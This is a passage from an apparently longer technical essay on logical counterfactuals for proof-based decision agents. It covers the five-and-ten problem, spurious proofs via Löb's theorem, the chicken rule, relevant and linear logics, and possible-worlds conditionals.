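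The second fault appears once the reasoner can prove that A returns 5, because the assumption that A returns 10 then contradicts its other premises. In classical logic anything follows from contradictory premises, so the reasoner can derive that U returns 0, or a million. The program from the first section that always outputs Low has this problem when someone else analyses it. The analyst can prove that Med would yield 3, but the program would output Low whatever the analyst proved.

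In the five-and-ten problem, the proof also causes the agent to reject the $10, and that rejection makes the proof correct. Before the search, nothing in the agent's code directly rules out the $10.

But a belief that makes itself true can be useful. Levine explains this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they cooperate. The argument has the same structure as the one for the $5, but it uses no vacuous truth and leads to a good outcome for both players.

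Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on proof-based agents concerns this kind of cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives the FairBot result, and *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* gives machine-checked proofs of how nine such programs play against each other. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) raises a concern, using Löb's theorem to argue that a policy will end up accepting any claim that it can show would be correct if accepted. This holds only if the policy's "accepting" obeys the same logical laws as provability, a strong condition for anything other than a formal prover.

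An agent that keeps the material conditional has to accept vacuous truths. To choose well, it must avoid the contradiction or the self-fulfilling proof, or make sure neither affects its choice.

### Searching short proofs first

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their agent treats the two actions unequally, since it needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both actions pay and take the action proved to pay more. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it searches the shortest proofs first, it takes the $10, because proving the actual payoffs requires only a few lines of U's code.

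But spurious proofs can be short too. Suppose U runs a long, complicated calculation before paying out on the $10. A genuine proof has to work through that calculation, but a spurious one can skip it because it only has to show that the agent won't take the $10. So making the universe harder to predict lengthens the genuine proof and leaves the spurious one about the same length.

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described this problem in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if its decision algorithm gave a certain output everywhere it runs. In his example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Another program sends the agent a proof, which the agent acts on if it validly shows that some action is best. That program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other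 action yields at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the claim about the other actions vacuously true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. It is valid, so the agent accepts it and gets 5 instead of 10.

This is like Zack's note to Pete, except that the note comes with a valid proof. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid proofs. He adds that a spurious proof can even lead to the right action. If the long calculation ends in a payout of 0, taking the 5 is correct, but the agent may do so without working out what the alternative pays.

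Proof length might still help to tell real conditionals from spurious ones. A reader of an earlier post by Slepnev suggested calling a conditional "silly" if the shortest way to prove it is to disprove its antecedent or prove its consequent. One reply was that someone could rig the formal system so that proofs that use neither method are longer.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example that doesn't rely on rigging. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. Since PA is consistent, action 1 should yield 10. But PA can prove "if I take action 1, I get 0". The proof supposes that the agent takes action 1. Then PA must have proved that action 1 yields 10. PA can also prove that the agent takes action 1, so it proves that the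 agent gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the agent gets 0.

That proof is short, and its conclusion still seems to be bad information about action 1. The proof is also harder to dismiss than the five-and-ten proof, because it doesn't begin by proving that the agent won't take the action. The Troll Bridge problem, discussed in its own section below, uses a similar argument.

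### Looking for the best outcome first

An agent can instead order its search by payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action and keeps the first one it can prove for that action. The agent then takes the action with the highest kept payoff. It has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, and so whether a given statement has a proof.

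For each action, this agent keeps either the true payoff or the first one on its list. It keeps a false payoff only if PA proves that the agent won't take the action. In that case, PA proves the conditional for every payoff, so the agent keeps the first one on its list.

In the five-and-ten problem, if ties go to the $10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5. So it wrongly takes the $5 if it starts with 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, but takes the $10 if it starts with 10 for both. Benson-Tilsen also proved that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only search order that guarantees the best action whatever the true payoffs are.

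Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that considers possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action to see whether Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof in PA that some action gets it $10. Suppose it checks "I take the $5 ⊃ I get $10" first. If PA proved this, the agent would take the $5 and get only $5, so PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so no such proof exists. The agent then checks "I take the $10 ⊃ I get $10", which PA can prove from U's code, and takes the $10. It never considers "I take the $10 ⊃ I get $0", because it stops before reaching the worse outcomes.

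Some spurious proofs can remain. In a comment on Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Benja Fallenstein considered an agent that checks the $10 first. That check succeeds, and PA can prove that it does, so PA proves that the agent takes the $10 and not the $5. It follows that PA also proves "I take the $5 ⊃ I get $10". This conditional is spurious but harmless, because the agent is already getting $10.

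The same reasoning works in general. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, it also proves that this action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent then either takes that action, which would make PA unsound, or takes another action that PA has proved leads to the best outcome. In the second case the conditional's antecedent is true, so the agent gets that outcome. Therefore, either there are no spurious proofs or the agent gets the best possible outcome. Slepnev had thought that his design made all spurious conditionals unprovable, but he was happy to learn that only the harmful ones needed to be.

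This agent chooses well in such problems, so it passes the fourth test from the first section, but its conditionals still fail the first two. If you asked why it rejected the $5, it could truthfully report a proof that taking the $5 leads to $10.

The method also needs a halting oracle, which nobody can build. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows that, for a large class of problems with finitely many actions and outcomes, an ordinary program can work out what the agent with the oracle would do. More seriously, the agent can recognise a good action only if PA can prove what it leads to. Soares and Fallenstein expect trouble when outcomes depend on chance, or when other agents are themselves searching for proofs about what this one will do.

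The agent also can't safely apply its method to other programs. If it is asked for the best action for the program that always outputs Low, it can answer Med, because it accepts the same vacuous proof about Med that the analyst does.

### The chicken rule

If the highest-utility agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action yields arbitrarily high utility, so it would want to take that action. Abram Demski remarked in the same discussion that this is an implicit version of an older repair, the chicken rule. Vladimir Nesov devised the rule, and Slepnev (2011) built an agent based on it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

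1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent immediately takes that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, the agent finds a payoff that PA proves the action leads to. If it can't find one for some action, it gives up.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff.

The rule works without the agent ever having to act on it. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so it never proves this. That also rules out a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, because PA also proves that taking it pays $10, and the two results together would imply that the agent doesn't take it.

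Slepnev applied the rule to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is always right. His universe program runs the agent's code twice, first to decide whether to put the million in the closed box and then to pay out. From this code, PA proves "closed box only ⊃ $1,000,000" and "both boxes ⊃ $1,000". If PA also proved, say, "closed box only ⊃ $42", it would prove that the agent doesn't take only the closed box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take only the closed box, so PA would be unsound. So the agent finds only the first two conditionals and takes only the closed box.

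The chicken rule builds into the agent's code the condition that Bonanno assumes in A1. As long as PA is sound, the agent can't use it to rule out any available action, so the agent's material conditionals stay informative. The agent's choice is still fixed, and someone reasoning in a stronger system can prove what it will be.

Benson-Tilsen finds this rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to an agent that uses probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action the agent assigns probability zero, but this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, which is smaller than any positive real number.

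The chicken rule also raises a safety concern. Gilboa was quite sure that you won't jump out of the window tomorrow, but an agent with the chicken rule can never prove that it won't jump if jumping is one of its options. If a bug in its prover produced such a proof, the agent would jump. The Troll Bridge problem shows that the rule can also fail when the prover works correctly.

### Proving things about a substitute

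Both of these repairs leave the agent reasoning about its own output. Another proposal avoids this by having the agent reason about a simpler program instead. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent supposes it is replaced by a program that only returns 10, and proves how much that program would get. It does the same with a program that only returns 5, then takes the action whose program would get more.

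This works in the five-and-ten problem. The program that always returns 10 gets $10, and the one that always returns 5 gets $5. The program that always returns 10 does return 10, so the antecedent is true and assuming it contradicts nothing. Because the proofs aren't about the agent, the agent can't make their conclusions true by acting on them.

Benson-Tilsen considered this idea in 2014 and agreed that it gives correct evaluations when payoffs depend only on what the agent does. But he wanted to understand agents that can, for example, recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, so he didn't use it.

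The main objection is that the substitution amounts to a causal intervention. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Here the variable is the agent's output, and the substitute cuts it off from the agent's reasoning. If the objection is right, the proposal is close to causal decision theory, which proof-based agents were partly meant to improve on in cases like Newcomb's problem.

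Before using this method, the agent would have to decide which runs of itself to replace with the simple program. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the universe program runs the agent twice, once to predict its choice and once to determine the payout. If you replace both runs, taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If you replace only the second, the prediction still comes from the original agent, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever that prediction was. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could therefore both use the method but disagree about which runs to replace.

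The chicken-rule agent doesn't face this question, because whatever PA can prove about its output applies wherever its code runs. If someone scrambled the universe program, the agent would still make the right choice as long as PA could prove the scrambled program equivalent to the original. An agent that uses substitutes has to find its copies before it can replace them. A commenter on Slepnev's post observed that anyone who can find every instance of the agent in the world has already solved the problem.

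Substitutes can also mislead when other agents read their code. Suppose an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on the opponent's. It would defect against a program that always cooperates, so an agent testing that substitute would conclude that it should defect, even if the opponent would have cooperated with the agent itself. You could require other agents to treat a program that always takes an action the same as one that chooses it, but the agent's designer usually can't control how other agents are built.

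Demski and Garrabrant give a related reason why the five-and-ten problem looks so easy to people. Someone who imagines putting a different agent into the problem has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, and Demski and Garrabrant think making that division is most of the difficulty. A planner with a simulator gets this division from its developers, much as Bob got the function R from Bonanno. Substitution is a good solution for such a planner, but it no longer needs the material conditional, because "The program that always returns 10 gets $10" is a statement about what a program does.

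## Relevant conditionals: requiring a connection between action and outcome

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem depends on a rule that infers "if I take the $10, I get nothing" from "I don't take the $10". The repairs in the previous section keep that rule and change how the agent searches or which program it reasons about. Relevant logics, also called relevance logics, drop the rule. In these systems, "if A, then C" holds only if A is used to derive C. This relevant conditional is written A → C to distinguish it from the material conditional A ⊃ C.

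In *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly*, written in the 1970s and published after his death, the logician Robert Meyer (2021) argues that a material conditional just combines two statements of fact into a longer one, whereas a good argument depends on connections. His example is the equation 0 = 2. Under the material conditional, it implies every statement because it is false. But if you treated 0 and 2 as the same number, as you might when counting flips of a light switch, where two flips return it to its starting position, you would still have no reason to treat 0 and 1 as the same. Meyer therefore denies that 0 = 2 → 0 = 1.

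### What relevant logicians reject

Ordinary logic allows all of these inferences:

- C. Therefore, if A, then C.
- Not A. Therefore, if A, then C.
- A and not A. Therefore C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* explains that relevant logicians object to inferring "if A then C" from either "not A" or "C", because the premise may have nothing to do with the conclusion. The first inference makes any conditional with a false antecedent vacuously true. The second is also bad for an agent, because one that knows it will end up with $5 could conclude "if I take the $10, I get $5".

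Logicians call the last pattern the principle of explosion, and it has a short proof:

1. A and not A. (This is the assumption.)
2. A. (From line 1.)
3. A or C. (From line 2, because an "or" statement is true if one part is.)
4. Not A. (From line 1.)
5. C. (From lines 3 and 4, by elimination.)

The earliest version of the proof known to Read (*Relevant Logic*, 1988) is from around 1200, when Alexander Neckam argued that if Socrates both is and isn't a man, then Socrates is a stone, and by the same reasoning a goat, a rose or a lily. C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis) rediscovered the proof in the twentieth century.

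To block the proof, you have to give up something that looks harmless. Most relevant logicians reject the inference in line 5, called disjunctive syllogism. A few, such as Neil Tennant, accept every line but deny that you can always chain valid steps into a valid proof.

Relevant logicians accept that A ⊃ C is true whenever A is false, because it only means "not A, or C", which follows from "not A". But they deny that you can use it as an "if". Inferring C from A ⊃ C and A requires eliminating "not A" from "not A, or C", which is disjunctive syllogism again. So an agent using relevant logic may well know that "I take the $10 ⊃ I get nothing", but it can't conclude from this that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing.

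### What counts as a connection

One formal test is variable sharing. If A → C is a theorem of a relevant logic, A and C must have at least one basic sentence in common. This rules out "if it is and isn't raining, then ravens are stupid". But it is only a minimum requirement, since relevant logicians also reject "C → (A → C)", which passes the test because C appears on both sides.

Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, who developed the best-known relevant logics, applied a stricter test to the proof. They numbered every assumption and labelled each later line with the numbers of the assumptions used to reach it.

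| Line | Statement | Assumptions used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I take the $10 | 1 |
| 2 | If I take the $10, I get $10 | 2 |
| 3 | I get $10 | 1, 2 |

You can make an assumption the antecedent of a conditional only if the line you have reached carries that assumption's number. "I get $10" carries the number 1, so it depends on the assumption that I take the $10.

Without some restriction, a proof can make an irrelevant assumption look relevant. You could assume A, assume C, join them into "A and C", and then take C back out. C would now carry A's label, although A wasn't needed to derive it. Anderson and Belnap prevent this by letting you join two statements only if they have the same labels. Read finds this restriction implausible, and Meyer thought that such labelling rules could look arbitrary. The Logic Notes' *Paradoxes of Implication* gives a neater version, which distinguishes pooling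 two premises from applying one to the other. Pooling gives you "A and C", but only a conclusion reached by applying premises to each other can support a conditional.

The standard system is called R. It also has a definition of truth in terms of worlds, which Meyer developed with Richard Routley. It uses a relation R between three worlds (the letter does double duty):

A → C is true at world a exactly when there are no worlds b and c such that Rabc holds, A is true at b, and C is false at c.

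This looks odd because the antecedent and the consequent are tested at different worlds. Edwin Mares interprets it in terms of information. World a contains links, such as laws of nature or conventions, and Rabc means that c contains everything that follows from the information in b given those links. In the five-and-ten problem, a could contain the code of the universe program U, b the information that the agent takes the $10, and c the information that it gets $10.

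Some of these worlds have to contain contradictions. If "A and not A" were false at every world, any conditional beginning with it would be true at every world, and vacuous truth would be back. (Impossible worlds come up again in the section on logically impossible actions.)

### What a planner loses

Disjunctive syllogism is a lot to give up. Suppose a planner knows that a traveller will come by bus or train, and then learns that the bus isn't running. It should infer that the traveller will come by train and send someone to the station. The Logic Notes asks readers to imagine solving a sudoku without this kind of reasoning. Fault diagnosis and scheduling also rely on it constantly.

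The philosopher Peter Geach thought it was absurd to reject disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or C" and "not A" to C. If "A or C" is true and A is false, he reasoned, C must be true. One reply is that A might be both true and false. Then "A or C" is true because A is true, "not A" is true because A is false, and C can still be false. Read doesn't want to defend relevant logic this way, and doesn't believe that anything is both true and false. He argues instead that an argument can be invalid even when its premises can't all be true and its conclusion false.

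Read also argues that "or" changes its meaning between lines 3 and 5 of the explosion proof. Sometimes "the bus or the train" means "if not the bus, then the train", perhaps because those are the only ways into town, and then elimination is valid. But you might also say "the bus or the train" only because you believe it's the bus. If you then learn that it isn't the bus, you lose your reason for saying "or", so you shouldn't conclude that it's the train and send someone to the station.

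That seems right about the traveller, but it means the planner has to store whether each "or" expresses a real connection or was inferred from one of its parts. This is more bookkeeping than ordinary logic requires. Zack's note to Pete raised a similar problem, because you had to know how the writer reached the conditional.

Beall (2013), in *Free of detachment*, suggests a simpler way to reason without disjunctive syllogism. From "the bus or the train" and "not the bus", you can still validly infer "the train, or else both the bus and not the bus". A rational person normally rejects the contradiction and expects the train. Beall thinks this last step belongs to a theory of rational belief, not to logic.

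A planner could have a default rule that rejects contradictions. This would be fine for facts about buses, but riskier when the agent supposes that it takes an action it has proved it won't take. From the supposition that it takes the $10 and the conditional "I take the $10 ⊃ I get nothing", the agent can infer "I get nothing, or else I both take and don't take the $10". If the default rule then rejects the contradiction, the agent is left with "I get nothing", the spurious conclusion that relevant logic was meant to prevent. The designer would have to turn the rule off inside such suppositions.

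### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Paraconsistency and relevance*, suggested relevant logic as a way to protect agents that search for proofs. His universe program returns 5 if the agent outputs 1, and 10 otherwise. He considers this sentence, called L:

(A() = 1 → U() = 5) and (A() ≠ 1 → U() = −200)

If the arrows are material conditionals, an agent that accepts L outputs 1 and so makes L true, as happened with the spurious proof about the $5. Armstrong argues that this no longer works if the arrows require a real connection. The agent may still output 1 because it accepts L, but that output doesn't make the second half of L true. He therefore thinks the argument for L would fail even if the agent kept the reasoning behind Löb's theorem.

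An agent that knows it will take the $5 can ask what would happen if it took the $10 without having any false beliefs, because the contradiction is between what it knows and what it supposes. One reader objected that a system that believes both A and not A has already made a mistake, so it needs better beliefs rather than a logic that tolerates contradictions. That is fair for a database with a wrong entry, but it doesn't really apply to this agent. The same reader also objected that nobody had explained why any particular one of these logics is right for this problem, which is harder to answer.

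Armstrong later discussed a compromise called adaptive logic, in which the reasoner uses ordinary logic wherever it has found no contradiction and a weaker logic, such as a relevant one, for contradictory premises. Suppose a planner has conflicting reports about whether a gate is open. It could still infer by elimination that the traveller is coming by train, but it couldn't use the conflicting reports to prove that the traveller is coming by submarine.

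If contradictions might turn up later, the planner marks each line of a proof with the premises it assumes are consistent. When it finds a contradiction, it withdraws the lines that relied on premises it wrongly assumed were consistent. An agent choosing an action could similarly label "A() = a" as potentially contradictory from the start, and reason from it only with relevant logic.

This is closer to how people reason than either logic on its own. But no program can determine in general which conclusions will survive every later correction, so an agent would have to act on conclusions it might withdraw if it thought for longer.

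Armstrong said that relevant logics "deserve at least a glance", but he doubted that they would solve the problems of updateless agents. He thought the most promising approach was a probabilistic one that replaces "if A then C" with P(C given A).

### A relevant proof that the $10 pays nothing

Relevant logic removes vacuous truth, but the agent in the five-and-ten problem can still infer "if I take the $10, I get nothing" from "I take the $5". The agent outputs numbers, so it can use arithmetic to make this inference.

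Meyer's relevant arithmetic, R#, combines the usual axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) with the logic R. It has no names for programs, so suppose a designer adds the number terms A() and U(), along with two axioms describing U's code: A() = 5 → U() = 5, and A() = 10 → U() = 10. Now suppose the agent has proved that it returns 5.

1. A() = 5. (Already proved.)
2. A() = 10 → 5 = 10. (From line 1, because things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.)
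3. 5 = 10 → 0 = 5. (Subtract 1 from both sides, five times.)
4. 0 = 5 → 0 = 10. (Double both sides.)
5. A() = 10 → 0 = 10. (From lines 2, 3 and 4.)
6. A() = 10 → U() = 10. (From U's code.)
7. A() = 10 → U() = 0. (From lines 5 and 6.)

So if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing. No step in the derivation is vacuous. Each line uses the lines it cites, and lines 2 and 6 use the assumption that A() = 10. The derivation needs only the equality and successor axioms of R#, the rule that you can multiply both sides of an equation, and the ordinary chaining of relevant conditionals.

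It also agrees with a general result in Slaney's *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (2024). In R#, the equation a = b implies c = d exactly when the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d. So 5 = 10 implies 0 = 10, because the differences are 5 and 10, and 5 divides 10. On a clock with only five hours, 0, 5 and 10 are the same hour, so a payoff of 10 is the same as a payoff of 0.

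Relevant logic does block some false conclusions. The same assumption doesn't imply a payoff of 7, because 10 and 7 are different hours on the five-hour clock. But this depends on how the programmer numbered the actions. If they are numbered 1 and 2, as in many toy examples, assuming that the agent takes the other action gives 1 = 2. These numbers differ by 1, which divides every whole number, so the agent can prove any payoff for the other action.

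Variable sharing doesn't help, because every equation is about numbers. In that sense they are all on the same topic.

The same problem arises even if the actions are bare symbols that can't be added or subtracted, such as "take-five" and "take-ten", as long as the payoffs are still numbers. Once the agent has proved that it takes the five, it can prove U() = 5. From the code, it can also prove take-ten → U() = 10. Together these give take-ten → 5 = 10, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

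The derivation does stop if the payoffs are also bare symbols. Slaney uses a three-valued truth table that shows this, in which a statement can be true, false, or both. If we assign "both" to the two actions and to the $5 and $10 payoffs, and "false" to getting nothing, then every premise is true or both, but "take-ten → get nothing" is false. Anything provable in R from premises that are true or both is also true or both in this table, so R can't prove that conditional from these premises.

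So Armstrong's proposal can work for an agent that treats its actions and payoffs as labels and ranks them with a separate list. But such an agent can't add up costs or calculate expected utility within its logic. This restriction is severe, and it seems strange because whether a banknote is worth taking shouldn't depend on whether the programmer wrote "10" or "ten".

Adaptive logic doesn't help with the numerical version, because it accepts every proof that the weaker logic accepts, and this is one of them.

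The derivation starts from a proof that A() = 5, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent will take the $5. But it replaces the vacuous step in the previous section's argument. In that step, "A() = 10 ⊃ U() = 0" was true because the agent took the $5, which made the antecedent false, whereas here the relevant version follows from A() = 5 by arithmetic. Whether the whole argument then works depends on whether something like Löb's theorem holds for relevant conditionals.

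### What relevant arithmetic can't prove

R# has one attraction for an agent that has to trust its own proofs. Slaney explains that you can show by very elementary methods, which R# itself can represent, that R# never proves a false equation and so never gives a wrong answer to a calculation. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because it doesn't show that R# is free of contradictions.

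Meyer hoped that R# would also prove everything that PA proves in the language of ordinary arithmetic. This would have followed if disjunctive syllogism were safe for theorems of R#, meaning that whenever "A or C" and "not A" were both theorems, C was too. It is safe in this sense for the logic R. But Friedman and Meyer (1992), in *Whither relevant arithmetic?*, found a theorem of PA that R# can't prove. The theorem contains no negation, but any proof of it has to use an axiom that does, namely that 0 is not the successor of any number. An agent that recognises a good action only by proving what it leads to may therefore miss some good actions if it uses R# instead of PA.

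Slaney describes a stronger system that recovers all the ordinary theorems. It adds an axiom under which every false equation implies that 0 = 1, and so that all numbers are equal, which brings back explosion for equations. This would make the system a poor choice for the five-and-ten problem, because once the agent had proved that it takes the $5, it could prove that taking the $10 yields any number of dollars.

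An agent that uses probabilities needs fractions, and the stronger axiom also solves a problem with them. Since 4/6 and 2/3 are the same number, "4/6 = 1" should imply "2/3 = 1". Written without fractions, this becomes "4 = 6 implies 2 = 3". R# can't prove that, because 2, the difference between 4 and 6, doesn't divide 1, the difference between 2 and 3. Slaney considers ways to add fractions while keeping R#, but each gives up some ordinary feature of fractions. In one of them, a fraction can equal a second one, and the second can equal a third, without the first equalling the third.

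R# also has trouble with "else". Meyer and Restall (1999) show in *“Strenge” Arithmetics* that no negated equation implies an equation in R#. So R# can't prove the second half of Armstrong's sentence L, "A() ≠ 1 → U() = −200". But it also can't prove "A() ≠ 1 → U() = 10", which describes what the "otherwise" line of his program does.

A designer could add the correct conditional as an axiom, but if the arithmetic also covers negative numbers, the bad conditional becomes provable again. Once the agent has proved that it outputs 1, it can prove U() = 5. The assumption that A() ≠ 1 gives U() = 10, and so 5 = 10. The difference between 5 and −200 is 205, a multiple of 5, so 5 = 10 implies 5 = −200. The agent concludes that if it output anything other than 1, U() would be −200.

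### Using an assumption twice

R includes contraction, the principle that you can infer "if A, then C" from "if A, then if A then C". In terms of Anderson and Belnap's labels, this means you can use the same assumption as often as you like. Contraction plays a central part in Curry's paradox.

Let K be the sentence "if K is true, then P", where P is any sentence, such as "the moon is made of cheese".

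1. If K, then if K then P. (This is just what K means.)
2. If K, then P. (From line 1, by contraction.)
3. K. (Because line 2 is what K means.)
4. P. (From lines 2 and 3.)

This argument has no negation and no contradiction for a relevant logician to contain, and every step uses its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that uses sets instead of sentences. The paradox has led several logicians to abandon contraction. R itself is safe as long as the language has no sentence like K, and arithmetic has none because arithmetical truth can't be defined in arithmetic.

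Arithmetic does have a close relative, however, in the sentence S from the proof of Löb's theorem, which is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". The proof uses the supposition that S is provable both to prove this conditional and to prove its antecedent. Combining the two uses requires contraction, which R allows, so switching from ordinary logic to R doesn't stop Löb's argument at this step. Meyer and Restall leave open how the logic of provability works in relevant arithmetic. But their system contains all of PA, so it contains Löb's theorem for the material conditional.

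The agent can still prove A() = 10 → U() = 0 without contraction, and the proof is slightly shorter. Slaney reports that, without contraction, a = b implies c = d only when the difference between a and b equals the difference between c and d. Line 4 of the derivation therefore fails, since 0 = 5 no longer gives 0 = 10, but the agent doesn't need that line. It can still get from A() = 10 to 5 = 10 and then to 0 = 5. It has also proved that it takes the $5, and so that U() = 5. If U() = 5 and 0 = 5, then U() = 0.

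### Linear logic

The best-known logic without contraction is linear logic, which treats formulas as resources (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Linear Logic*, 2006). "$1 → candy bar" means that you can exchange a dollar for a candy bar, after which the dollar is gone. To copy or discard a formula freely, you have to mark it specially.

Jessica Taylor used linear logic to model the five-and-ten problem. The model begins with a single resource, Start, and two rules:

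- Take five: Start → End and $5
- Take ten: Start → End and $10

Either rule uses up Start, so the agent can apply only one of them. It looks for the proof that ends with the most money, finds that taking the ten gives it $10, and carries out that proof as a plan. It can consider both plans without supposing anything false, because a plan it hasn't carried out is a different way of using up Start.

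Taylor then adds the agent's source code. When the agent takes a note, it also gets a token recording which note it took, and from the token it can infer that its program returned the matching output. Because the agent gets the token only by acting, in this model it can't learn its program's output before choosing and use that to rule out an action.

This keeps both actions open elegantly, but most of the protection comes from Taylor's rules, which, like Bonanno's assumption A1, prevent the agent from knowing its choice too early. Taylor also considers what happens if the agent learns that its program returns "five". Taking the ten then leads to a contradiction, which in this version of linear logic yields anything, including $1,000,000. An agent that looks for the highest guaranteed payoff would therefore take the ten. Taylor says this is essentially the same solution as searching for the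 best outcome first, which Benson-Tilsen had already studied with material conditionals.

In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a discussion of the model, Taylor explains that the main aim was to create a precise setting in which an agent has real options and its choice still matches the output of a fixed program, rather than to solve spurious conditionals. The model does well on this more modest aim.

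Strict resource-counting would also cause trouble in Newcomb's problem. The agent needs to use the fact that its program outputs "closed box only" twice, for the prediction and for the choice. If it could use that fact only once, it couldn't connect the two. Taylor avoids this by letting the agent copy facts about program outputs freely, which restores contraction for exactly the facts that involve self-reference.

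### Evidence without influence

Even if someone solved all the problems with arithmetic, a relevant conditional could still be bad advice, because A can be relevant to C without bringing C about. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, so "if the barometer falls, there will be a storm" can help you decide whether to take a coat, but holding the needle still won't prevent the storm.

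Zack's note to Pete has the same fault. Relevant conditionals chain together, so Zack can reason from "Pete plays" to "Pete has the higher card", and from there to "Pete wins". The note is bad advice even though every step uses its premise.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the same kind of chain runs from taking only the closed box to the prediction, and from the prediction to the $1,000,000. A one-boxer will accept this chain as a reason to take one box, but a two-boxer won't. Mares's reading doesn't settle which of them is right, because his links carry information and needn't be causes. You could restrict the links to causal laws, but then which conditionals are good advice would depend on your theory of causation.

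Relevant conditionals are also too strict for most everyday planning. In R, A → C implies (A and B) → C, whatever B is. So if "I take the train → I arrive by ten" is true, "I take the train and it breaks down → I arrive by ten" must also be true. Since the second is false, so is the first. A planner would have to list everything that could go wrong before it could accept any conditional about trains.

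Some relevant logicians have therefore built separate theories for "if I were to" conditionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Mares and André Fuhrmann, in which "if A were true, C would be" is true when A → C holds at every world that a further relation picks out for A. The train conditional can then be true even though trains sometimes break down, as long as the relation doesn't pick out worlds where this train does.

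## Possible-worlds conditionals: what would happen in the nearest world

In a possible-worlds theory, "if I take the train, I arrive by ten" is true if you arrive by ten in the nearest worlds where you take the train. If trains are running normally today, your train also runs normally in those worlds. "If I take the train and it breaks down, I arrive by ten" can still be false, because its truth depends on worlds further away. In relevant logic, by contrast, the first conditional is true only if you would arrive by ten even when the train breaks down.

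### Stalnaker's and Lewis's definitions

Stalnaker's theory uses a selection function, f. For any statement A and any world w, f(A, w) is the world most similar to w among those where A is true. The rule is:

"If A, then C" is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w).

If A is true at w, the most similar world where A is true is w itself, so Stalnaker's conditional is true if C is true at w and false if it isn't, just like the material conditional. The two can differ only when A is false, because the material conditional is then automatically true, while Stalnaker's depends on whether C is true in the most similar world where A is true.

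Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $5. The nearest world where it takes the $10 has the same money on the table and the same payout rules, so the agent gets $10. "If it took the $10, it would get $10" is therefore true, and "if it took the $10, it would get nothing" is false.

This doesn't change if the agent is certain that it will take the $5. Bonanno's agent needed assumption A1 because its beliefs covered only the worlds it hadn't ruled out. A possible-worlds conditional can reach a world that the agent has ruled out. Once Bob has decided on the left faucet, every world he considers possible still has its hot water on the left. In the nearest world where he turns the right faucet, the plumbing is the same, so he gets cold water. He can work this out afresh instead of remembering what he believed before he chose. (The definition does need some possible world where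 the antecedent is true, which is a problem for a program that can prove what it will output.)

Lewis's theory is similar but allows several worlds to tie for nearest. He counts "if A, then C" as true when C holds in all of the nearest A-worlds. His full definition is a little more complicated because it allows for the possibility that there is no nearest A-world, only an endless series of ever nearer ones.

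Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about a coin that nobody tosses. A world where someone tosses it and it lands heads seems just as near as one where it lands tails. For Lewis, "if I had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is therefore false, and so is the same statement about tails. Stalnaker accepts conditional excluded middle, which says that either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" is always true, because his selection function picks a single world, and in that world the coin lands either heads or tails.

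It seems implausible that there is a fact about which way an untossed coin would have landed. Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, describes Stalnaker's later solution. Several selection functions may be equally good, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. "It would have landed heads" is then neither definitely true nor definitely false. But each function makes either that conditional or "It would not have landed heads" true, so conditional excluded middle still holds.

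### Gibbard and Harper's formula

The expected utility formula in the first section left the term "P(S if A)" unexplained. Gibbard and Harper replace it with the agent's credence in a possible-worlds conditional:

EU(A) = P(A □→ O₁) × U(O₁) + P(A □→ O₂) × U(O₂) + …

"A □→ O" means "if the agent did A, outcome O would follow".

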